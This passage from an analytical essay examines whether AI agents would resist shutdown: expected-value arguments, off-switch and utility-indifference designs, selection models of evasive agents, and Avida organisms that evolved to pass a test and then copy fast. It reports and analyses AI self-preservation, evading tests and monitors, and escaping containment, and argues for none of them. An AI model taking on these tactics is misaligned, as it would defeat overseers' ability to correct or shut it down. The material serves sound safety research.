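| The attempt stops the planned shutdown, but there is a 20% chance that people notice and shut the agent down for it | (0.1 − 0.2) × 100 = −10 | 1 | No |
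| The agent's goal counts interference with shutdown as a loss of 20 | 10 | 1 + 20 = 21 | No |

An agent that gives in because it would probably get caught may behave differently once it is better at hiding. If the chance that people notice falls from 20% to 5%, the gain becomes (0.1 − 0.05) × 100 = 5, and prevention benefits the agent again. The agent's goal is the same in both cases, so its good behaviour while weak would have been poor evidence of what it would do later.

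An agent whose goal can be achieved soon has little reason to resist shutdown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as quickly as possible. Hoarding resources, inventing new technology, and most schemes for disabling an off switch would delay the delivery.

Even an agent with a limited goal may keep running after the goal seems to be met. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again and again, because no check makes it completely certain. Each check is worth less than the one before, but a pure maximiser will carry on as long as no alternative scores higher, and it has to stay in operation to do so. If finishing is worth 100 and the chance of a miscount is one in a thousand, another check is worth at most 0.1, so even a small penalty for using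 time and electricity would end the checking. Designers who want a machine to stop when its job is done therefore need to penalise continuing as well as set a limited target.

Designers can also make obedience part of the goal, as in the last row of the table. But a big enough task outweighs a fixed penalty. If V were 1,000 instead of 100, preventing the shutdown would gain 100 and lose 21. A penalty can also be worded too narrowly. One for ignoring a stop order doesn't cover jamming the radio so that no order arrives, or misleading the operators so that they never send one.

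### Whether the argument holds for most goals

The examples so far use goals that their writers picked. Several researchers have tried to establish mathematically whether the argument holds for goals in general.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled what an agent would do in a region of the universe whose state it doesn't care about, such as the one where people live. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its actions can use up or produce resources. It gives a value to each region's final state and picks the strategy that makes the sum of these values largest.

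Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if an agent can extract resources from a region it doesn't care about without permanently losing resources, and can use them to do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy interferes with the region. An agent that cares a little about the region will still interfere whenever U > u + Δu, where u is the most it can achieve elsewhere without outside resources, U is what it can achieve there with the region's resources, and Δu is the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states.

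In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and its goal is to have as many 1s as possible. Suppose there are two regions of three bits each (these numbers are illustrative), every bit in region A is 0, and only region A counts toward the goal. Using region A alone, the agent can burn one bit to set another to 1, for a total of 1. If it burns all three bits in region B, where the people live, it can set all three bits in region A to 1. So u is 1 and U is 3, and the agent is sure to burn something in region B unless the most it could lose there is worth at least 2.

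The agent doesn't leave region B alone just because there is more energy elsewhere, since it can take both. It will trade with people instead of robbing them only as long as trade brings in more.

However, these theorems are about resources, and the paper is less convincing on survival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares place the agent outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can destroy it. To represent death, they suggest a rule that the agent loses all its effective actions if certain regions enter certain states, but they admit that this is crude and somewhat ad hoc. They also assume perfect maximisation, which no real machine can achieve.

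Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 that deals with shutdown more directly. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains it in detail before criticising it. In a simple case, an agent can either enter an off state and stay there forever, or go into a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. Suppose the three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Of the six possible orders, two put the highest reward on the off state and four put it in the room. If the room had 99 states, shutdown would be the best choice in only one order in a hundred. The theorem extends this kind of count to a wide class of problems and shows that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards, the agent does best by choosing the option that leaves more states within reach.

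Thorstad replies that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. An agent that values the off state at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, whatever other agents might do. Counting shuffled versions would help predict how real machines behave if training picked values more or less by shuffling them, but Thorstad sees no good argument that it does.

He also describes a variant of the problem, called Dreamland, in which the off state is replaced by a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now choose Dreamland, so designers could solve the problem by adding it. If someone objects that a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, and counting states can't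 show that agents will avoid the off switch either.

Thorstad adds that Turner and colleagues' theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and doesn't show that machines would try to disempower humanity. That matters for predictions of catastrophe, but a survival drive is still a worry because it would involve avoiding shutdown.

Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would end its existence and the other would prolong it, because it could care about anything, including whether it is running.

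When Sia faces a sequence of choices, it is biased towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. It takes today's prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow warns that this isn't the same as a bias towards staying alive. Given a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that leaves a survivor with further choices, Sia would choose the roulette under most randomly selected desires. He does find that Sia will often protect its desires from change, so he accepts that it may resist a shutdown meant to change them.

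Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. In his model, an agent has more power alive than dead if, by surviving, it can still bring about everything that would have happened after its death, and other things too. He argues that this is usually so, because a surviving agent could do nothing. He proves that when survival only adds options, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra options let the agent do better whatever its goal is, it will almost certainly choose survival, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

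The disagreement with Gallow is largely about whether staying on and doing nothing is the same outcome as being off. It is the same for an agent that cares only about coffee, but not for one that may care about its own existence, and Tarsney acknowledges that he is idealising here. His model also makes no prediction about the roulette case, because each option there offers something the other doesn't. He concedes that most real choices are like this, which limits what the thesis can predict, though he expects it to predict better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

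All this work uses random goals because we don't know what goals a machine would have. But the builders of a self-maintaining machine would give it a particular job, probably a long one, so whether it had a reason to resist shutdown would depend more on that job than on the average over all possible goals. It would also depend on what else the machine valued, since an agent can find something useful without pursuing it at all costs. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks language models already have enough moral understanding to make similar trade-offs, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, though a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it could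 act.

### Designs that would make an agent accept shutdown

The solution in Russell's essay is a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values, but which doesn't know exactly what they are and has to learn about them from people's choices. If a person reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine was about to do something wrong.

Russell and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, analysed this as the off-switch game in 2016. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10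 = 7. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

The robot has less reason to let a person switch it off as it becomes more confident, especially if people make mistakes. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7. If the person also makes the wrong decision one time in five, waiting for that decision is worth only about 7.9, so the robot overrules the person. That would be fine if the robot's confidence were justified, but its designers may have given it a mistaken model of human values, which is when people most need the switch.

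In utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, designers add a compensating term to the agent's utility so that it expects to score as much after a shutdown as it would have by carrying on. In the earlier example, a shutdown would then be worth 100 to the agent, so it would gain 0.1 × (100 − 100) = 0 by preventing one.

The compensation has to be about right. If it is only 80, the agent gains 0.1 × 20 = 2 by preventing shutdown and loses only 1. If it is 120, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down. Even with perfect compensation, the agent has no reason to keep the switch working or to tell anyone it is broken. Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that such an agent also has no reason to make sure any new agents it builds will accept shutdown.

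The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving agents incomplete preferences. Such an agent would have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between a shorter run and a longer one. For instance, it would prefer fetching two cups of coffee in an hour to fetching one, but would have no preference between fetching two cups in one hour and fetching five in two hours.

Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If an agent were exactly indifferent between the two runs, adding a sixth cup to the longer one would make the agent prefer it. Thornley's agent would still have no preference. It therefore won't give up coffee to delay a shutdown, because it would have less coffee at any given run length and doesn't count the extra time as a gain. The calculation with pV doesn't apply to this agent, since it requires a longer run to be worth more than a shorter one.

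The usual objection is that agents with gaps in their preferences can lose out, much like Omohundro's traveller. Such an agent might swap two cups in one hour for five cups in two hours, and then swap that for one cup in one hour. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with less than it had. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. A self-improving agent also might not bother to fill the gaps. Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs, which do little harm to an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit them.

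In 2024 Thornley and colleagues tested whether training can produce such preferences. They trained simple agents in small grid worlds, using a reward that shrank when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to collect rewards efficiently at each length and chose between lengths more or less at random. This shows that the method can work in a simple setting, but a grid world is very different from a factory that runs for decades.

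The designers of a self-reproducing agent must also decide in advance whether switching off the original ends the run if a copy has already started. If they count only the original, the agent may accept shutdown but leave a copy that continues the work. Whether people can stop that copy depends on whether it has inherited the same preferences.

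## The view that natural selection will favour machines that try to survive

Natural selection could also give machines a tendency to survive, as Michna's example of two life forms suggests. Evolutionary biologists have defined the conditions for selection more exactly, and none of them involves genes or living cells.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection:

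1. Variation: its members differ from one another.
2. Heredity: later members resemble the earlier ones they come from.
3. Differences in reproduction: some kinds leave more copies or offspring than others, because of the ways in which they differ.

Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects variation because companies, armies and private users want different things from AI and will adapt general models to their own purposes, giving them different goals and rules.

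Heredity is the easiest condition to meet. Anyone who copies a file of weights also copies whatever training has put into it. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Hendrycks calls this condition "retention" because it requires only that new systems resemble old ones, and the machines don't have to do the copying themselves.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't evolve into humans' successors until they can replicate without any human help. A population of machines that people copy can still evolve, but what it evolves towards depends on why people copy one machine and not another.

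As for the third condition, people install and imitate some AI systems more than others. Accuracy and low cost help a system to spread, but Hendrycks thinks less welcome traits might help too. He imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to turn off and one that daily operations rely on so heavily that turning it off would be a nuisance. People are more likely to turn off the first, so the second is more likely to survive and be copied.

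The same trait has to meet all three conditions. Suppose an AI agent talks its operator out of shutting it down, but only because of something that came up in that conversation. Later copies won't inherit the behaviour unless it gets into the weights, the standing instructions or something else they receive.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose a large population of software agents contains two kinds that copy themselves equally often. The indifferent kind does nothing to avoid removal, and the evasive kind is somewhat harder to remove. In each generation, people remove 10% of the indifferent agents and 5% of the evasive ones (all figures in this example are illustrative).

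The ratio of evasive to indifferent agents then grows by a factor of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.056, per generation. If 1 in 1,000 agents is evasive at the start, the ratio is 1 to 999, and evasive agents make up half the population after ln 999 / ln (0.95 / 0.90), or about 128 generations. This does not require anyone to want evasive agents, or any agent to know that it is evasive.

Now suppose people also run a check that detects and discards a share d of the remaining evaders. The factor becomes 0.95 × (1 − d) / 0.90. If d is more than about 5.3%, the factor is below 1 and evaders decline.

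| What people do each generation | Change in the ratio of evaders to others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of the indifferent kind and 5% of the evasive kind | × 1.056 | Evaders reach half in about 128 generations |
| The same, plus a check that discards 3% of the remaining evaders | × 1.024 | Evaders reach half in about 293 generations |
| The same, plus a check that discards 10% of the remaining evaders | × 0.95 | The ratio halves about every 14 generations |
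| Remove 50% of the indifferent kind and 25% of the evasive kind, with no check | × 1.5 | Evaders reach half in about 17 generations |

In the last row, people remove far more agents of both kinds, and the evaders take over much faster. Removing more agents helps only if it also makes evasion less effective.

The example assumes that copies inherit the trait perfectly and that evaders copy as fast as the rest. It also assumes that removal rates never change, although people might well react before half their agents had become hard to remove. The population is assumed to be large enough for luck not to matter, but a single evader might disappear before anyone copied it. The example also leaves out the possibility of a third variant. If one arose that could also fool the check, it would spread at the original rate of 1.056, so a check that works today may only delay the spread of evaders.

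The most important assumption is that people decide which agents to remove but not which to copy. Boudry and Friederich, among others, object in *The Selfish Machine?* that people decide both, as they do with domestic animals.

If a generation lasts a day, 128 generations take about four months. If it lasts a year, roughly the doubling time Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, they take more than a century. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could modify themselves thousands of times an hour and so pass through millions of generations in a human lifetime. But extra copying doesn't speed up selection for evading removal unless people also remove agents more often. If an operator reviews the agents once a month, there are 12 rounds of removal a year, however often the agents copy themselves.

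### Evolution in digital organisms

Researchers have been letting programs evolve for more than 30 years. Tierra, built by the ecologist Tom Ray, ran small programs in the memory of a simulated computer. Ray wrote the first one, which was 80 instructions long and only copied itself, sometimes with errors. He didn't give the programs a task or score them. They competed for memory and processor time, and when memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted some of them, mostly the oldest.

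Shorter programs soon spread because they could copy themselves faster. Then parasites appeared, including one 45 instructions long that had lost the code for copying itself and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that these were followed by hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites, programs that were immune to parasites, and eventually programs that cooperated to reproduce. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* adds that cheats then invaded the cooperators.

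Parasites have also appeared outside Ray's system. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started with a hand-designed replicator that copied others of its kind with a small chance of error. Short parasites arose almost immediately and had an advantage because they took less time to copy.

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a second well-known system, Avida, in 1993. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a standard run, which begins with one program of 100 instructions on a grid of 60 by 60 squares. About 15 of the instructions do the copying, and the other 85 only provide material for mutation. Each new copy is placed on a neighbouring square and replaces any program already there. A run lasts about 10,000 generations, and each program averages 0.85 mutations per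 generation.

Unlike Tierra, Avida lets the experimenter reward programs for useful work. A program that adds two numbers, for instance, may get extra processor time, which lets it copy itself faster. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers choose the tasks and the rewards. They don't pick which programs copy themselves, though, so Avida lies somewhere between breeder selection and blind selection.

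Avida also produced the result that bears most directly on evading human control. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts assembled by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes it. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations without their also evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

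Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and organisms then evolved to do them only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism that suddenly became faster than its ancestors.

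Programs this small can't understand what a test is. Ofria's check deleted fast copiers that showed their speed, so the fast copiers that survived were those that happened to hide it. A developer who tests AI models for unwanted behaviour and discards those that fail could likewise end up keeping models that hide it, particularly if the test is easy to tell apart from ordinary use.

All these experiments began with a program written to copy itself, whereas in *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues began with random code that couldn't. They repeatedly joined two short programs together, ran the result so that each could overwrite parts of the other, and separated them again. Although there was no score to maximise, programs that copied themselves tended to arise, even with random mutation turned off, because the programs' changes to one another supplied enough variation.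 This is less surprising given that John Koza, a pioneer of evolved programs, had earlier found self-replicating ones by random search, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes.

The experiments are good evidence that copying with errors can produce cheating and evasion that nobody planned. They are weaker evidence that it can produce attempts to survive. An Avida organism has no way to defend its square, so selection mostly favours fast copying. Many living things also spread without lasting long, such as Pacific salmon, which die soon after they spawn. A kind of AI agent could likewise become common because it is easy to copy, even if each copy did nothing to keep itself running.

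These worlds also suited evolution unusually well. Ray designed Tierra's instructions so that a random change would often leave a working program, whereas a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it. AI models are less fragile than ordinary software, since developers routinely retrain a model slightly and get one that still works.

### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Companies and states compete, and he expects those that let machines make more decisions with fewer checks to beat those that don't. Human intentions would then have less and less influence over which designs succeed. As evidence, he points to how AI has changed since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by following rules its programmers could inspect. Later systems learned from data and became much more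 capable, but even their makers don't fully understand them.

His second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps something spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon become rare.

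Hendrycks concludes from these premises that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish and to have no motive to cooperate with people. His example is a company that replaces the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options than a law-abiding agent, so it will sometimes earn more, and rivals will copy it. He also expects the process to reinforce itself, because selfish agents would weaken people's control and so leave more of the outcome to natural selection.

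The history of AI only partly supports the first premise. Developers gave up transparent systems because opaque ones performed better, which shows that competition influences their choices but not that they have lost control of them. Having more options also doesn't always help an agent. If it breaks the law and gets caught, its owner may lose customers or pay a fine larger than the profit, so designs that allow lawbreaking spread only where enforcement is weak.

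Hendrycks also considers whether the widespread cooperation in nature undermines the second premise. He examines several causes of cooperation and doubts that they would protect people. Animals evolve to help their relatives, for example, because relatives share many of the same genes. An AI system shares almost everything with its copies and very little with humans, so this kind of selection would favour helping the copies.

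Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. He says that an AI that automates a task and puts a person out of work is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable ones. Neither kind of system has to resist being switched off. Most influential AI agents could therefore be selfish in Hendrycks's sense and still be passive tools.

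His narrower claim about self-preservation is that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. This is true of a variant, which must leave copies to last, but not of every copy, as the salmon shows. How much selection favours resistance to shutdown therefore depends on whether a copy that runs longer leads to more copies. It probably does for a factory that builds other factories, but running longer may make no difference for an agent that finishes its work in a minute.

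### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published a more detailed version of the argument in the journal PNAS. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. A system could become evolvable well before it matched human intelligence, and they think the danger could begin at that point.

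Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection is blind. Researchers already practise breeding when they use evolutionary methods to improve the instructions they give to language models. A program called AutoML-Zero went further and evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, rediscovering some core ideas of machine learning. Müller and colleagues consider the ecosystem scenario much more dangerous because traits such as taking resources or evading restrictions would spread. They cite the parasites of Tierra as a preview.

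They don't regard breeding as safe, though. Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them, partly because the traits they wanted had little to do with escape. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at getting out. Developers, by contrast, breed AI systems for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people as well as at its job. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's own account, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that when control over reproduction is imperfect, selection most strongly favours traits that help systems escape it. Bacteria evolved resistance to antibiotics in this way.

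AI could also evolve faster than living things because its copies can inherit what earlier systems learned. When an AI agent learns something in use, its developer, or perhaps the agent itself, can write the lesson into the weights or into an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how a model behaves. Every later copy then starts with that lesson, whereas a blacksmith's children aren't born with the muscles their parent built at the forge. Developers can also merge two models into one. An agent that can program might even work out what it lacks and borrow the code from elsewhere, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

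The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to argue that evolution doesn't depend on biology, separates this effect from ordinary selection:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of some trait a system has, such as skill at avoiding removal, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks the population average. The first term is selection, and is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the average change in the trait between a system and its copies, weighted by how many copies each system leaves. If random mutations are as likely to raise z as to lower it, the second term averages out to zero. But if every system learns enough to raise z by one point, and its copies inherit the gain, the average rises by one point per generation without any selection. Developers can make the second term negative by retraining each new copy to accept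 shutdown. If it outweighs the first term, the trait declines even though selection favours it.

Müller and colleagues accept that AI hasn't crossed two thresholds, because people still maintain the systems and limits on deployment keep evolution from being open-ended. In *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026), they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do so. They grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. The experiments show copying, but they weren't designed to test whether the copies would differ in ways that affected their spread.

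To prevent such a move, Müller and colleagues propose three main kinds of control, each of which bears on one part of the evolutionary process:

- People would have to approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself, so that it couldn't reproduce freely.
- Developers would record where adapters and merged models came from and review them, much as a breeder keeps track of pedigrees.
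- Routine tests would make deception costly, so that deceptive variants no longer had an advantage.

They also want licensing, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system. In the institute's account, central human control of reproduction must be "absolute and complete". The worked example suggests that partial control can be enough, as long as evaders lose more from it than they gain by evading. Complete control becomes more important if new ways to evade keep appearing, since each one restarts the process.

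Tests look the least dependable of the three, for the reason Ofria discovered. Müller and colleagues concede something similar in their reply, arguing that people can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, which limits how well tests can find rare but catastrophic failures. Controlling copying doesn't require judging a system's motives, but regulators would first have to know which systems the controls should apply to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the line between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to govern until somebody defines it with measurable thresholds.

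### Traits that aid survival and drives to survive

A trait can help something persist even if that thing has no idea that it exists. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread, but it has no brain and no representation of itself or of staying alive. It has a survival drive only in the broad sense, unlike a person who fears dying and plans to avoid it.

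Hendrycks says explicitly that his argument only requires AI systems to behave as though they intend to maximise their fitness. Lions and liver flukes behave this way without intending to, and he thinks evolved AI systems could too. In the worked example, an agent might count as evasive simply because it uses an unusual file format that makes it awkward to uninstall.

The difference shows when the threat changes. Ofria's organisms stopped copying when they received particular numbers, so the trick failed as soon as the numbers changed, and producing another took further mutation and selection. A machine that represented its own survival as a goal, and could plan, might devise a second trick itself as soon as the first one failed. To find out which kind of machine they had, engineers could expose it to a threat unlike any its ancestors had faced and see whether it found a new way to avoid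 it.

Selection might still produce the second kind eventually. Among machines that can already plan, a variant that has its own continued operation as a goal could avoid many dangers that a fixed habit wouldn't protect it from. But this planning also takes computing time and might make the machine easier to notice. None of the digital organisms in these experiments could plan, so the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

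A trait can do enormous damage even with no drive behind it. Microbes called cyanobacteria had no goal when they began to fill the atmosphere with oxygen more than two billion years ago, but they made much of the planet uninhabitable for the life already there. Evolving robots could also do damage without having a goal. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots wouldn't need human-level intelligence to do serious harm, since large numbers of them could cooperate as ants and wasps do. Researchers already evolve robots, but as *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* points out, this is artificial selection, because the experimenter decides which robots reproduce.

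## The view that machines will stay passive because people choose which ones are made

Experimenters who evolve robots in laboratories decide which robots reproduce, and AI developers have similar power over their models. Several philosophers and scientists expect this control to keep machines passive. They think animals try to survive because of how evolution produced them, and that machines with a different origin need not do the same.

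### Intelligence without a survival instinct

Replying to Moravec, Warwick and others, Whitby (2000) complained in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* that almost everyone who predicted a robot takeover had left out the robots' motivation. Warwick treated superior intelligence as enough to gain power, but the cleverest people don't rule human societies. Dominating people would also take robots great effort, and Whitby saw no reason to think they would bother unless somebody malicious programmed them to.

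In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained why people expect intelligent machines to have a drive to dominate. Intelligence helped our ancestors to dominate one another, so we tend to confuse intelligence with that drive. But intelligence is a means of pursuing goals and doesn't supply them. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals of surviving and reproducing, and wired them into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems have no such history, so their "intelligence and survival are decoupled" and engineers can choose the goal. Zador and LeCun add that intelligence and dominance don't always go together in animals either. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone.

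The animal examples are about dominance, though. An elephant that doesn't want to dominate other elephants will still try to save its own life, so the argument that machines won't try to survive depends entirely on the claim about history.

The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from motivation: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he adds that a machine with a will to power would be a helpless "brain in a vat" unless people built its processors, power supply and robot bodies. This argument relies on low closure, meaning that the machine depends on people for its parts. It applies to present AI systems, but a machine that can maintain and reproduce itself does not, by definition, have that dependence. Pinker also trusts engineers to test what they build, and notes that deaths from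 industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century.

A machine that never evolved a tendency to survive could still reason its way to one, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, makes this argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). In a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, Bengio writes that language models may also pick up self-preservation by imitating human writing, where it is a common theme. Although the models did not evolve by natural selection, the people who wrote their training data did. Zador and LeCun's essay does not address this argument.

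LeCun has since proposed a design that would address it, in which machines can act only to serve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*, the two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some simpler ones, such as not swinging an arm around near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun calls the guardrails the equivalent of instincts. He therefore expects machines to have drives, but ones that their builders choose. In a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he says such machines should be safe by design, unlike large language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning, so his design is no reassurance about the models now in use.

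LeCun is nonetheless relaxed about those too. In July 2026, agents built by the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". But Omohundro's chess robot also does what its designers asked for, and it causes harm through the methods it chooses. Better sandboxes would limit the harm without changing how an agent chooses its methods.

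On 12 October, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction. He said that present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that developing it with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also expects progress to be gradual, with no superhuman machine appearing suddenly. These arguments differ from the one in his 2019 essay, that intelligence is separate from the drive to survive. That argument is supposed to hold however clever machines get, whereas the claim that AI isn't clever enough stops being true once machines improve.

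### Darwinian spaces

Hendrycks argued that AI evolves, contrary to what Zador and LeCun assumed. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to him in Philosophical Studies in 2024. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but object that the conditions are only a minimum, which very different processes can meet, and that Hendrycks's conclusions hold for only some of those processes.

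They compare these processes using a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. He places evolving populations in an abstract "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. These include how accurately members copy themselves, whether they have specialised reproductive parts, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Textbook cases of natural selection cluster in one region, and marginal cases lie further away. For example, successful empires grow at their neighbours' expense but don't have offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate.

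AI differs from the textbook cases on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random copying errors and recombination | Unclear, but possibly deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, with some parts designed from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals' systems and older ones |
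| Selection | Blind | By people who can foresee some of the results |

The first three rows matter because natural selection builds complex traits by accumulating small advantages within a line of descent. If developers redesign their systems every year and borrow the best ideas from competitors, no line lasts long enough to accumulate them in the usual way. But less Darwinian evolution isn't always safer, because a harmful piece of AI software could spread faster when developers borrow from one another.

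Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. People can guide evolution by choosing which variants to try or which to keep, and the second has more effect. For example, a breeder who waits for random mutations still decides which animals reproduce. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it makes little difference in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution occurs either way, but they argue that the kind of selection greatly affects which traits evolve, and that only blind selection tends to favour selfishness.

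### Domestication

People who hold this view think domestication is a better model for AI than evolution in the wild. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, because developers decide which to build, copy and release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

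Dogs are an example of this kind of control. People kill dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from breeding, and most breeds are friendly as a result. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) adds that breeding has made some animals both tamer and, in certain ways, cleverer, as guide dogs need to be.

However, domesticated animals and machines can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could develop AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping complete control over which ones it copies. Selection can also favour traits that people like but that don't do them much good. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) includes obsequiousness among the traits that developers have selected for in language models.

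Domestication also hasn't removed the survival instinct from animals. In a 2025 summary of Boudry and Friederich for general readers, Boudry points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He contrasts them with an animal in a Douglas Adams novel that has been bred to want people to eat it. Boudry thinks developers should similarly aim for AI systems that never resist being switched off or reprogrammed. This may be easier than breeding the survival instinct out of cattle, because machines have no wild ancestors to inherit it from. If Bengio is right about imitation, though, language models may pick it up from human writing.

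### The Siberian foxes

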